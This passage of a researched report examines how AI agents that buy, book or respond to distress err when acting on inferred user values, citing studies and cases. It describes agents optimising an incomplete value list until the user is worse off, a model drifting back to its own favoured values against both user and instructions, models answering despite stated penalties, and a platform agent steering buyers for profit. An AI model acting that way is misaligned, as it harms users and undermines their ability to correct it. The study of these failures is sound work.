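Most users won't enter values for every decision, so an agent has to estimate B and L as well as p. Shaikh and colleagues used Horvitz's rule to decide when their assistant should interrupt with a suggestion, and had a language model estimate the possible gains and losses. A mistake about B or L can matter as much as a mistake about the user. If the agent estimates the loss on the hotel room at $50 when it is really $200, the threshold falls from 91% to 71%. At 76% confidence it would then book the room, and she would lose $32.80 on average.

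### When to ask first

The agent could also ask the traveller, which takes her time and interrupts her, reducing her benefit by q. If she answers reliably, the agent books only when she wants the room, so asking brings her pB − q on average. Asking is better than booking without asking when q is less than (1 − p)L, the expected loss that her answer would prevent. For asking to be better than doing nothing, q must also be less than pB.

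The table shows the average result for her when p is 0.76, B is $20 and q is $2.

| Loss if the map is wrong | Do nothing | Act | Ask first |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200 | $0 | −$32.80 | $13.20 |
| $5 | $0 | $14.00 | $13.20 |

At this level of confidence, the agent should book if less than $8.33 is at risk and ask if more is, so it should book at $5 and ask at $200. An agent that can't ask could reasonably risk $63. Being able to ask at low cost therefore makes acting alone much harder to justify.

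Horvitz pointed out that letting the agent ask questions replaces the single threshold with two. In this example, the agent should do nothing if p is below 10% (q ÷ B), because even a question isn't worth her time. If the loss is $200, it should ask between 10% and 99%, and act alone only above 99% (1 − q ÷ L). If the loss is $5, it can act alone above 60%. If the question cost her more than $4, asking would never be the best choice when the loss is $5.

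People sometimes give wrong answers, or answers they would change a week later. *CAPTURE* (2026) models this with a fixed chance that the answer is wrong. In this model, an agent does better by asking and following the answer than by deciding without it when the cost of the question plus the answer's error rate is below the agent's own error rate, with all three on the same scale. The paper presents this as a theoretical result, not as evidence of how accurate real answers are. In the $200 example, asking is worth $13.20 if the traveller's answers are always right, $6.88 if 10% are wrong and $0.56 if 20% are wrong.

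An agent has less reason to ask questions when mistakes are easy to undo. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that simulates a user's possible answers and estimates how much each would improve its next action. It then compares asking first with acting and letting the user correct the result. In a test with ambiguous questions, the agent asked less when users could correct its answers, and it needed fewer questions and corrections in total than the other methods.

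In a simulated kitchen, where the agent couldn't rely on later corrections, it satisfied 56% to 59% of users' hidden preferences when given examples of other users. An agent trained to ask questions satisfied 44%, and it asked roughly five times as many questions. All the users were simulated, and real users may not notice when something needs correcting.

An agent can also reduce the possible loss by doing less. When LookOut couldn't identify the day of a meeting, it opened the calendar at the relevant week instead of guessing. An agent booking travel could similarly hold a refundable room. If the traveller would pay $5 to avoid the effort of cancelling, the possible loss falls from $200 to $5, and 76% confidence is enough.

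### Whether language models follow the rule

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) found in *Value of Information* that using one confidence level, such as 80%, for every decision works only if the level suits the task and the penalty for asking a question. They tested Gemini 2.5 Flash on a guessing game in which identifying an animal earned 1 point and diagnosing a disease earned 10. The best confidence level was 90% when the penalty for each question was low, but 50% when it was ten times higher.

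The paper's method calculates whether each question's expected benefit exceeds the penalty for asking it. It beat the best alternative at the three lowest penalties and lost at the two highest. At the highest penalty, it scored −0.96, although it could have scored 0 by asking nothing. An agent with accurate estimates wouldn't ask questions that leave it worse off on average, so the model probably overestimated the value of some answers.

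Describing the stakes to a model and letting it choose whether to act is also risky. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) let models answer exam questions or decline. A correct answer earned 1 point, declining earned 0, and a wrong answer incurred a penalty of up to 100 points. With a penalty of 10, a model should answer only if it is at least 91% sure. Yet the models kept answering almost every question as the penalty rose, and telling them to use their confidence when deciding whether to answer made almost no difference.

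Wang and colleagues then applied the threshold to the models' stated confidence themselves, instead of leaving that step to the models. On the hardest exam, with penalties of 10 or more, this improved the results of all ten models. GPT-5-mini's score, adjusted for the size of the penalty, rose from −0.54 to −0.09. But every model still scored below zero, the score for declining every question. The rule was correct, but it couldn't make up for the models' overconfidence, which made p too high.

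*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports a more encouraging result. GPT-4o was told to decline whenever its confidence fell below a stated level, and its behaviour changed with that level. Applying a threshold may be easier for models than working one out from a penalty. Until someone tests this on decisions about users, it is safer to have ordinary code calculate the threshold and block any action whose confidence falls below it.

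### Claims that must all be true

Many actions depend on several claims in the map. For example, a non-refundable package might suit a traveller only if she accepts an early flight, likes large hotels and will pay extra for a quiet room. If each claim has a 76% chance of being right and the claims are independent, all three are right only 44% of the time (0.76³). Booking is then worthwhile on average only if the loss from a wrong booking is at most 0.8 times the gain from a right one, compared with 3.2 times if the booking depended on a single claim.

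The claims may not be independent. If they all rest on the agent's reading of one email, they tend to be right or wrong together. The chance that all three are right could be from 28% to 76%, and separate accuracy figures for each claim can't narrow that range. If the claims were independent, the agent would need to be about 91% sure of each to be 76% sure of all three.

If the agent asks the traveller about one claim and she confirms it, the chance that the package is right rises from 44% to 58%. A second confirmation raises it to 76%. Showing her the whole package and asking once would often be easier. The agent could also book the flight and the hotel separately, so that one wrong claim doesn't spoil both.

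### Rare states

A very accurate detector can still be wrong in most of its alarms. Suppose it looks for an emotional state that 1 user in 1,000 is in. Its sensitivity is 90%, meaning it detects 90% of the users in that state, and its specificity is 99%, meaning it clears 99% of the others. Among 100,000 users, 100 are in the state and the detector finds 90 of them. It also raises a false alarm for 999 of the other 99,900. Only 90 of its 1,089 alarms, about 8%, are right.

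The detector's overall accuracy is 99%. A program that never raised an alarm would score 99.9% and help nobody.

If only 8% of a detector's alarms are right, an agent should act on one only if the benefit of acting correctly is more than 11 times the harm of acting wrongly. Asking a gentle question might pass that test, but calling the user's family probably wouldn't. If 1 user in 10 were in the state, the same detector would be right in 91% of its alarms. An accuracy figure measured on a group where the state is common is therefore a poor guide to the detector's accuracy among users in general. The distress detectors now in use have this problem.

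A second alarm would raise the probability from 8% to 89% if its errors were independent of the first alarm's. Errors about the same user are seldom independent. For example, software may repeatedly mistake a user's dialect for anger.

The same problem affects ordinary preferences. Horvitz initially trained LookOut on 500 messages that called for the calendar and 500 that didn't. Suppose a program trained on such an even mix gives a message an 80% chance of being about a meeting. If only 5% of the user's real messages are about meetings, the actual chance is about 17%. LookOut kept learning from its user's behaviour, which could correct some of this error. An agent first trained on other people's data needs a similar adjustment when a preference is rarer among its users than in that data.

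### Choosing between options

An agent often needs only to pick the better of two options, which it can do by predicting how much more the user values one than the other. If the predicted and true differences both follow a normal distribution centred on zero and correlate at r, the agent picks the better option with probability ½ + arcsin(r) ÷ π, with the angle in radians. This probability is about 56% when r is 0.2 and about 80% when r is 0.8.

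This calculation is only an illustration, because the twin studies measure correlation across people, while an agent has to compare two hotels for one person. A map could do well at one task and badly at the other. The calculation does show that a positive correlation isn't enough to justify letting an agent choose alone.

Under the same assumptions, the agent captures a share of the possible benefit equal to the correlation. If a perfect choice between two hotels would be worth $30 more to the traveller than a coin toss, an agent with a correlation of 0.2 gains her $6 on average. Showing her both hotels could gain her the other $24, if her own choice is reliable.

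When an agent has more options to choose from, it tends to favour those the map overrates. If it ranks 100 hotels, the top one may be excellent, or it may be the one the map is most wrong about. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) shows that whether choosing higher-rated options helps depends on how often very large errors occur. If errors follow a normal distribution, choosing a higher-rated option still helps, though by less and less. If huge errors are common enough, the highest-rated options can be worse than those rated slightly lower.

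For errors of this second kind, they estimate how selective an agent can safely be. If the correlation between predicted and true value is 0.9, choosing more narrowly than the top half could be harmful. Choosing safely from the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995. Hotel ratings may well contain huge errors, since one missing fact, such as a nightclub downstairs, can make a highly rated room useless. An agent could protect its user by offering a short list of good hotels, checking each for such problems, and not relying on small differences in the map's predictions.

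### When the list of values is incomplete

Most accuracy scores cover only the claims a map contains, so a map can get every claim right and still leave out something the user cares about. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell studied what happens when a powerful agent keeps optimising an incomplete list of what a user cares about (*Consequences of Misaligned AI*, 2021).

In this model, a person cares about several things and more of each is better, but limited resources keep her from having unlimited amounts of everything. The agent knows only some of these things and keeps improving its score on them. It has no reason to protect the others, so it takes resources from them whenever that raises its score.

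The paper's example is a recommender system that optimises two of four goals, but the same arithmetic works for a trip. Suppose the traveller cares equally about a low price, a central location, quiet and free time, so her satisfaction is the sum of her scores on the four. As in the paper, the squares of the scores can add up to at most 100. The agent's list of her goals contains only price and location.

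| Stage | Price | Location | Quiet | Free time | Agent's score | Her satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Halfway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The agent's score rises throughout. Her satisfaction rises too at first, so an early check would show that the agent is doing well. Her satisfaction then falls below where it started.

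Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that, under two conditions, an agent optimizing any fixed, incomplete list of what a person values eventually makes her worse off without limit. The first condition is that pushing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or bad for her. Diminishing returns on everything she values, together with some technical assumptions, can produce this condition. The second is that at least one thing missing from the list can get bad enough. In the table, her loss is limited because no score falls below zero.

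The proof also assumes that the agent optimises the same list indefinitely. An agent that books one hotel within a budget can do only limited harm, so the danger is smaller than the theorem implies. The theorem applies better to an agent that manages a user's calendar and spending for years and keeps finding small savings by sacrificing things the user never mentioned.

An agent can limit the harm by leaving everything outside the list unchanged. Any improvement in its score is then a real improvement for the user. This is hard when nobody knows what is missing from the list, but the agent could approximate it by staying close to arrangements she already likes. For example, it could look for a cheaper fare on her usual train before suggesting a night bus.

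Another way is to update the list regularly. If the list contains what she cares about most at the moment, small changes are guaranteed to help her, provided the agent doesn't waste resources. As the agent improves those things, others become more important, and she has to revise the list before the agent goes too far. The agent must change things slowly enough for her to react, and it mustn't interfere with her ability to correct it. In the model, combining regular updates with keeping everything else fixed leads to the best outcome she could have.

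She can also switch the agent off. If the agent might waste resources in the worst possible way, her safest policy in the model is to switch it off immediately, which brings her no benefit either. To switch it off in time, a real user would need to notice that she was losing quiet and free hours, but she may be looking only at the price.

### Losses that money doesn't measure

The threshold doesn't require dollar amounts. Horvitz rates all outcomes on a scale from 0 to 1, including ones like a missed wedding or a wasted evening, but someone still has to judge how much worse one is than the other.

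An agent could ask the traveller how sure it should be before acting without her. If she says 90%, she is treating the loss as 9 times the gain, and if she says 99%, as 99 times the gain. People can probably answer this more easily than they can put a price on missing a wedding. But few people have a clear sense of the difference between 99% and 99.9%, even though 99.9% implies a loss about ten times as large.

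Averages are also a poor guide to losses that nothing can make up for. A thousand bookings that each save the traveller $15 would outweigh a missed wedding if she valued it at $10,000, but she may reject any such trade. For these losses, a fixed rule is better than a calculation. However confident it is, an agent could always ask before it reveals a secret, sends an angry message or changes a plan that involves her family. She would lose some time to unnecessary questions, but the rules would still protect her when the agent's confidence scores are wrong.

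Other losses are easy to leave out of L because they come later or fall on someone else. After one embarrassing mistake, the traveller may stop using the agent and lose its future help. A message that reveals her sister's illness may harm the sister more than it harms her.

### Errors shared by many users

The threshold treats each user separately, but millions of people may rely on the same model. If a million travellers each have an independent 24% chance of getting the wrong hotel, about 240,000 of them will, and the number will rarely differ from that by more than 1,000. If one shared error decides the outcome for everyone, there is a 24% chance that all million get the wrong hotel. The average number of mistakes is the same in both cases, but the shared error can affect about four times as many people at once.

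*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) traces this concern to Kleinberg and Raghavan, who showed that institutions that share a model lose the protection of having different decision-makers. According to *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026), Kleinberg and Raghavan found that a shared scoring rule can look best to each institution and still leave society worse off than noisier independent judgements would. The same paper describes later work on how systems with shared components can reject the same people. So if one agent misreads a user, its competitors might misread her too.

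Switching to another company's model may not help much. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models tend to make similar mistakes. But *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) found that estimates of how much models agree beyond chance can fall almost to zero, depending on which models and questions researchers choose and how much agreement they expect by chance. Nobody seems to have measured how often different companies' agents misread the same user in the same way.

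Shared errors can also change which options are available. If most agents wrongly assume that their users don't mind early flights, airlines will see strong demand for them and may cut later ones. Travellers who choose their own flights would then lose options too. No single agent would count this in L, because its own booking has almost no effect on airline schedules.

These errors are also the easiest for a developer to correct, by using real answers from a sample of users, as Zhang and Ma did with their twins. Errors specific to one traveller would remain, so her agent would still have to ask her.

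## The cost of errors when an agent buys, books or negotiates

Suppose a traveller has used her agent only for work trips, and her values map contains the entry "prefers a hotel next to the station". She chooses these hotels for work because she arrives late, but on holiday she would rather stay in a quiet guesthouse. The agent applies the entry to a holiday and books four nights beside the station at $180 a night, without showing her a guesthouse that costs $150.

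How much this mistake harms her depends mainly on whether she notices it and whether she can still cancel. If the room is refundable and she reads the confirmation that evening, she loses ten minutes. If the room is nonrefundable, she can stay, paying $120 more than at the guesthouse and losing some sleep, or she can move and lose $720. But she may not notice the mistake, because the hotel is decent and she doesn't know the guesthouse exists. In that case, the hotel gains, the agent's developer loses nothing, and a poorly designed memory system will store her stay as further evidence that she likes station hotels.

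Researchers have mostly tested these steps one at a time, starting with how an agent fills in what the user didn't specify.

### Filling in missing details

An agent books through a tool call, a structured request to a program with a field for each detail, such as the date or seat class. Users rarely supply every detail. *Latent Preference Modeling for Multi-Session Personalized Tool Calling* (Yoon, Kim and Kim, 2026) introduces a benchmark, MPT, in which a model has to fill the empty fields from the user's history. In one example, a user has booked a cheap restaurant, visited a free attraction and rented a compact car. When she asks for a flight, the model is expected to choose economy class, although her history contains no flights.

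The benchmark has 4,695 such requests and 459 histories, which average about 15 conversations each. It covers five preferences: spending little, spending a lot, following a particular celebrity, saving energy and doing things alone. The table gives F1 scores for requests that contain no other clue to the missing value. In the first three columns of scores, the model reads the user's whole history, and the columns differ in how often the right value appears in that history. The last column adds PREFINE, a memory method that Yoon and colleagues designed.

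| Model | Appears several times | Appears once | Never appears | Never appears, with PREFINE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.53 | 0.48 | 0.21 | 0.40 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.65 | 0.52 | 0.14 | 0.30 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.44 | 0.30 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 0.48 | 0.34 | 0.19 | 0.40 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.19 | 0.27 |

Every model did far worse when it had to apply a preference to a choice the user had never made before. The memory framework Mem0 didn't help with those requests. The five models averaged 0.16 with it, compared with 0.18 when they read the whole history.

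PREFINE has a model write a short hypothesis about the user's general preferences after each conversation. A second step checks the hypothesis against everything the user has done so far and sends it back for rewriting, up to five times, if it fails. The check accounted for most of the accuracy in a test with the three smallest models, where F1 was 0.58 with it and 0.13 when the system rewrote its hypotheses five times without checking them. But PREFINE scored only 0.17 on values missing from the history when that history also contained choices that suggested the opposite preference.

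The benchmark treats thrift as a single preference that affects every kind of spending, so it counts booking business class for the user with the compact car as a mistake. That assumption may fail for real purchases, because a person might save on cars and meals to afford a better seat. In a check by Yoon and colleagues, 19 people mostly agreed on which options express thrift, but that doesn't show that the same customers choose those options together. The benchmark's users are also assembled from existing dialogues, and their preferences never change.

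The scores don't reflect how much an error costs, either. Booking the wrong class of seat can cost hundreds of dollars, while forgetting a heater's energy-saving mode might cost a few cents, but each counts as one field. F1 also combines fields the model left empty with fields it filled in wrongly. An empty field might prompt the agent to ask the user, while a wrong one can lead it to buy the wrong thing without asking.

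### A market with real goods

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) let agents trade people's real belongings. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 Anthropic employees for less than ten minutes each about what they wanted to sell, what they might buy and at what prices. Each employee's agent had $100 to spend. For a week the agents posted listings, haggled and closed deals on the company's chat system without consulting the employees, who then met to exchange the goods. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total.

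One agent bought its owner a snowboard identical to the one he already had. It had judged his taste correctly but didn't know he owned that snowboard. A better map of his preferences wouldn't have prevented the purchase, and a map showing a stronger preference for that snowboard would have made the purchase more likely. An agent that shops also needs to know what its user already owns, which a short interview about preferences may not cover.

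Anthropic also ran three more versions of the market at the same time, without exchanging the goods. In two of the four versions, each person was equally likely to be represented by Claude Opus 4.5 or by Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. For the same item, an Opus agent got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, in a market where the average price was about $20. Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65, while Haiku sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38. The average participant bought or sold about five items, so a weaker agent would have cost them roughly $14 over the week and closed about two fewer deals.

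The people Haiku represented didn't seem to notice their loss. Participants rated Opus's deals 4.05 on average and Haiku's 4.06, on a scale from 1 to 7 where 4 means fair to both sides. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 with Haiku, a split that could easily arise by chance. Weak bargaining caused this loss, but a wrong map entry can cause one that is just as hard to see.

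Instructions about bargaining style made little difference. Sellers who told their agents to be aggressive got about $6 more per item, but mainly because they had asked for higher prices in their interviews. This suggests that getting the user's minimum price right in a values map matters more than getting their bargaining style right.

The trial shows that delegation can work when the sums are small and the people on both sides are colleagues. The participants were volunteers who worked for the company that makes the agent, and the company gave them the money they spent. Of these participants, 46% said they would pay for such a service. None of the four markets had people bargaining for themselves, so the trial can't show whether the agents did better or worse than the participants would have done.

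### Advising the user or acting for her

*Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of using the same agent. In the study, 243 people played a trading game in groups of three. Each player held coloured chips, with a private value for each colour, and over nine turns the players proposed trades that the others could accept or refuse. Everyone played three games. In one, they could ask an adviser to suggest a move. In another, they could ask a coach to comment on a move they had planned. In the third, they could let a delegate move for them, but they couldn't veto its move. All three ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash, and players were paid partly by results.

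The table shows what share of the largest possible gain groups achieved, and which kind of help players would choose if they played again. The share for unaided groups comes from 72 people in an earlier study.

| Help available | Share of possible gain | Players who preferred it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.54 | 21% |
| Adviser | 0.54 | 44% |
| Coach | 0.56 | 15% |
| Delegate | 0.62 | 19% |

Players liked the adviser best but did best with the delegate, though the delegate's advantage over unaided groups is uncertain (p = 0.033 before correction for multiple comparisons, 0.10 after). The delegate tended to propose larger trades that also benefited the other player. Players who had access to the delegate but made all their own offers gained 0.218 on average, compared with 0.179 in the unaided groups, but this difference could also be due to chance (p = 0.16 after correction).

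Players using the adviser sent its suggested offer unchanged about 71% of the time. Zhu and colleagues think the players' edits removed some of the best trades. In this game, the agent couldn't be wrong about what a player wanted, because the researchers had assigned the value of every chip and given those values to the agent. Edits could therefore improve the agent's strategy, but there were no errors in its map to correct. A traveller who changes her agent's suggested hotel may be discarding a good deal, or she may be correcting for a mistaken entry about station hotels in her map. The experiment estimates what delegation is worth when the map is perfect. With an inferred map, the delegate's advantage would shrink, because users could correct for the map's errors by editing an adviser's suggestions.

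### What an accurate map reveals to a seller

Even a fully accurate map can cost users money, because a seller can infer the most they would pay from how their agent shops. Suppose a room normally sells for $180 a night and the traveller would pay up to $240. A seller who works out her limit could ask for $235, which is $55 more than the normal price.

Alavi and Nozari (2026), in *When Agents Shop for You*, tested whether a seller could work out such a limit. They wrote six descriptions of people shopping for headphones, from a graduate student on a tight budget to a serious audiophile, and assigned each a maximum price that the buyer's agent never saw. The agent talked with a seller's agent for up to four turns. Another model then read the conversation and estimated the most the buyer would pay. The last column of the table gives the estimates made after a program removed every mention of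 the buyer's job, habits, possessions and finances from the conversations.

| Buyer | Assigned maximum | Average estimate | Personal details removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate student | $50 | $88 | $91 |
| Recent graduate in a first job | $100 | $104 | $112 |
| Marketing professional | $150 | $163 | $173 |
| Travelling consultant | $200 | $260 | $241 |
| Music enthusiast | $300 | $377 | $366 |
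| Audiophile | $500 | $510 | $486 |

On average, each extra dollar in the assigned maximum raised the estimate by a dollar (a slope of 1.00). Removing the personal details lowered the slope only to 0.93, because the agents revealed the buyer's limit through how they shopped. The student's agent questioned whether a $90 pair was worth $40 more than a $50 pair, while the audiophile's agent asked about technical specifications and didn't object to a $400 price. Removing all financial language from the original descriptions lowered the slope to 0.85, so words such as "tight budget" explain only part of the effect.

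In a second set of conversations, where the agent received only a maximum budget and an instruction to keep it secret, the slope was 0.21. Such an instruction can therefore protect a number fairly well, but an agent that acts on a detailed description reveals information with every sensible question it asks.

The result is strong for this set-up, with 720 conversations, but the set-up favours the seller. Claude Haiku 4.5 played every part, so the buyer's questions and the estimates of its maximum price relied on the same assumptions about what an audiophile would ask. Alavi and Nozari also set the maximum prices by guessing what each type of person would pay. When they wrote three descriptions for the $300 level, the average estimates were $290, $386 and $480. Estimates for a real graduate student who has saved up for excellent headphones might be off by $200 or more. The researchers made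 the estimates only after each conversation had ended, and the seller couldn't raise its prices, so no buyer in the experiment paid more as a result.

Sellers could use the same information to offer poorer customers a discount. But the student might not get one, because the average estimate of $88 was well above her limit of $50. A seller who relied on that estimate would lose the sale.

Alavi and Nozari propose defences such as using an intermediary that hides who the buyer is, or switching between several profiles. Either would make the agent's help less personal. An agent could also ask every seller the same fixed questions, collect the prices, and consult the map only when choosing among the offers. This should reveal much less about the buyer when sellers post prices. It would help less in a negotiation, because every counter-offer depends on what the buyer wants.

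### When the model prefers different values

An agent can also fail to follow a correct map. Suppose the traveller ranks security above self-direction, so she wants refundable tickets and a fixed plan. A model that leans towards self-direction may keep steering her towards an open itinerary, and correcting her map won't help because the map is already right.

*Model vs. User* (Liscio, Arzberger and colleagues, October 2026) examined such conflicts in ten-turn conversations. The researchers used two pairs of opposed values from Schwartz's circle: self-direction against security, and universalism (concern for everyone's welfare) against power. A model playing the user pushed for one value, and the researchers steered the assistant towards the same value or its opposite, either with written instructions or by altering its internal activations. They measured the result with a probe, a small program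 trained to estimate from those activations which values a text expresses.

Without steering from the researchers, all three assistants favoured self-direction and universalism. When the steering conflicted with the user, the value the assistant already favoured prevailed in 39 of 48 cases. It made little difference whether the user or the steering supported that value.

The most worrying case for an agent is one in which the user and the written instructions agreed. In scenarios about universalism and power, both pushed Llama 3.1 8B towards power. It moved that way for three or four turns, then drifted back, and by the seventh turn it was again expressing more universalism than power. An agent could drift in the same way even with an accurate map in its instructions and a user who confirms it. Altering the model's activations kept its direction steadier, but sometimes reduced its replies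 to repetitive loops.

The figure of 39 out of 48 somewhat overstates how little influence users have, because a case counts for the assistant's favoured value if that value scores higher on average, even when the user has moved the assistant halfway towards her own. When the user pushed and the researchers didn't steer, the assistants generally shifted in her direction. The probe is only moderately accurate, and nobody has compared its readings of these conversations with human judgements. All three assistants are open models that are small or old by the standards of 2026, and none bought anything. Liscio and colleagues recommend testing steering in both directions. For an agent that books travel, that would mean giving it two maps with opposite values and checking whether its bookings differ as much as the maps do.

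A shared bias of this kind would matter more when agents vote than when they shop. One wrong ballot barely affects the voter, so she has little reason to check it, but a million ballots that are wrong in the same direction can change the result. Researchers have so far tested parts of a system for voting through agents, but not agents that cast binding votes. Jairo Gudiño, Umberto Grandi and César Hidalgo (2024) trained language models on Brazilians' choices between policy proposals from the 2022 presidential election. The models predicted people's other choices better than the assumption that everyone backs all the proposals of the candidate closest to their politics. This comparison matters because digital twins tend to make people look more partisan than they are.

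At Google DeepMind, Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues (2024) had a model draft statements for groups discussing political questions, predict how each member would rank the drafts, and pick a winner from those predictions. Participants preferred the model's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time. They also read the result, criticised it and cast their own votes, so a wrong prediction about one of them wasn't treated as her position without her having a say.

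### When a worse choice is worth the effort saved

Delegation can make economic sense even when the agent chooses less well than its user. According to Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025), in *The Coasean Singularity?*, people want agents for the results they achieve, and will accept somewhat worse decisions in exchange for less effort. Suppose the agent saves the traveller three hours of planning and she values her time at $20 an hour, for a saving of $60. If the agent has a 24% chance of choosing the wrong hotel, delegating pays as long as a wrong hotel costs her less than $250 on average. The station hotel, where she lost $120 and some sleep, probably meets that condition. If she would have chosen badly herself 10% of the time, the limit rises to about $430.

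The comparison also favours agents when the user would otherwise do nothing. Few people would ask 40 hotels for a discount, but an agent can do so easily and keep negotiating for months. Shahidi and colleagues expect agents to be less swayed than people by advertising and by contracts, such as some phone plans, designed to exploit customers' poor forecasts of their own use.

The size of an agent's errors probably depends on how many things the user cares about. Someone selling a house mostly wants a high price and a quick sale. Someone buying one may care about the commute, the schools, the layout, the noise and the resale value, and small mistakes about each can add up to the wrong house. On this reasoning, people should let agents sell for them sooner than buy for them, with booking a hotel somewhere in between.

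It also matters who supplies the agent. A user might bring her own, or use one that a shopping platform provides. The platform's agent may have better data, but the platform could profit from steering her towards certain products. If it did, she would get a worse deal even with an accurate map. One of the chapter's authors works for Amazon, though the chapter discusses this risk openly.

The chapter presents an argument rather than an experiment, and it leaves the overall effect on welfare to future research. The main weakness in the case is that users can see what they gain by delegating but not what they lose. The traveller knows that she saved an evening, but she doesn't know about the guesthouse. Users will therefore tend to delegate too much, and experience alone may not correct this, since some Project Deal participants were content with the weaker model.

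### Who pays for a mistaken purchase

Existing contract law already covers much of what agents do when they transact on people's behalf, and it mostly leaves users to bear the losses from errors. Anthropic writes that the legal frameworks for such models "simply don't exist yet", which is broadly true of rules written specifically for them.

Nearly every American state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, under which software agents can form a contract even if no person reviewed the terms. The official commentary treats such an agent as a tool whose user is responsible for the results. The Act lets a person escape some mistakes that she makes herself when dealing with a seller's software, but it doesn't clearly extend this to mistakes by her own agent. A Canadian tribunal applied similar reasoning to a seller in 2024, when it rejected Air Canada's suggestion that its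 chatbot was responsible for its own actions and made the airline compensate a passenger whom the chatbot had misinformed about fares.

Shoppers in the European Union can usually cancel an online purchase from a business within 14 days without giving a reason. This rule would cover a second snowboard from a shop, though the buyer might have to pay the return postage. It wouldn't cover the traveller's hotel or train, because it excludes accommodation for fixed dates and most passenger transport.

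She could instead try to recover her loss from the company behind the agent. According to Shahidi and colleagues, it remains contested whether the law should hold the person who delegates responsible or make developers pay regardless of fault. They describe the EU's 2024 product liability directive as the most advanced attempt so far to deal with the problem, because it extends liability to software and its updates. But the directive covers injury, damaged property and lost data, not purely financial losses such as the price of an unwanted room. It also applies only to products put on the market or into service after 9 December 2026.

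Company terms narrow her options further. OpenAI's terms of use from December 2024, for users outside Europe, capped its liability at the larger of $100 or what the user had paid for the service in the previous 12 months. For someone paying $20 a month, that is at most $240, a third of the cost of the station hotel, and she would first have to show that OpenAI was at fault. Consumer law overrides such caps in some places. Her case would be easier to make if the agent had logged that it inferred the entry from her work trips and never asked her to confirm it.

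## The cost of errors when a system responds to a user's emotional state

After a third cancelled train, a traveller writes to her agent, "I can't do this any more." She may be fed up with the journey, or she may be suicidal. If she is suicidal and the agent only looks for another train, it has missed the danger she is in. Warning her sister that she might harm herself would be a false alarm if she is just fed up. The agent can also read her correctly and still respond badly, for example by agreeing with a foolish plan because she sounds upset.

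A more accurate emotional map would reduce misses and false alarms, but it wouldn't necessarily improve the responses. In some experiments, giving a model more information about the user made its responses worse.

### What ChatGPT does when it detects distress

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15% of weekly ChatGPT users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, put the number of weekly users at 800 million the month it was published, so 0.15% would be about 1.2 million people. About 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15% show signs of unusually strong emotional attachment to ChatGPT. These groups overlap.

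The estimates are based on what people typed, so they don't measure how many were in danger. OpenAI warns that small changes in measurement can alter the figures considerably, and that a system has to tolerate some false positives to find a useful share of the real cases. OpenAI's post doesn't include the number of false positives. Because the state is so rare, most alarms would be false even if a detector wrongly flagged only 1 in 100 other users.

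OpenAI reported that, on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, the version of GPT-5 released that October followed the company's guidelines in 91% of cases, compared with 77% for the previous version. The company selected conversations that were likely to go wrong, so failures should be rarer in ordinary use. The score doesn't distinguish between replies that failed because the model didn't detect the danger and those that failed because it detected the danger but answered badly. The standard is also uncertain, because psychiatrists and psychologists who judged whether replies were desirable agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

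Since September 2025, OpenAI has also moved some conversations that show signs of acute distress to a reasoning model such as GPT-5-thinking, which it says applies its safety guidelines more consistently (Axios, *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis*, 2025). Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, said the switch is temporary and happens message by message. A false alarm does little harm, since the user still gets an answer, although from a model she didn't choose.

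A false alarm can do more harm if ChatGPT contacts someone else. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an optional feature that lets adults nominate a friend, relative or carer, who has a week to accept. If the software detects talk of self-harm that suggests serious danger, ChatGPT first tells the user that it may notify this person and suggests ways for the user to start the conversation. A small team of trained reviewers then reviews the case, aiming to finish within an hour. If they agree that the danger may be serious, the contact receives a short message that says self-harm came up in a worrying way and asks them to check in, but includes no part of the conversation. OpenAI concedes that a notification "may not always reflect exactly what someone is experiencing". Parents can receive similar alerts about a teenager's linked account.

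### When the system gets someone's age wrong

OpenAI's age prediction system estimates age rather than emotion, but it shows in more detail what happens when an automated system misjudges a user. *Age prediction in ChatGPT* lists some of the signals, including the general topics someone discusses, the times of day they use ChatGPT and how long the account has existed. If these suggest that a user may be under 18, ChatGPT switches the account to a version for teenagers, even if the user gave an adult's date of birth. This version limits graphic violence, sexual or romantic roleplay and content that promotes extreme dieting, among other things. The user can keep using the account and sees no advertisements.

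An adult can appeal to Persona, an outside company that checks a live selfie, a government ID or, in Italy, possibly both. Persona deletes the images within seven days, and OpenAI never receives them. Once someone has verified their age, OpenAI stops predicting it.

OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* says that wrongly classified users "will always have a fast, simple way" to restore full access. However, the help page offers verification at any time only to adults who lost the adult version when their age prediction was updated. Others have to check whether their account has the option. For a while, the phone apps also showed the option to people who couldn't use it. Anyone can object by email to the use of their data for age prediction.

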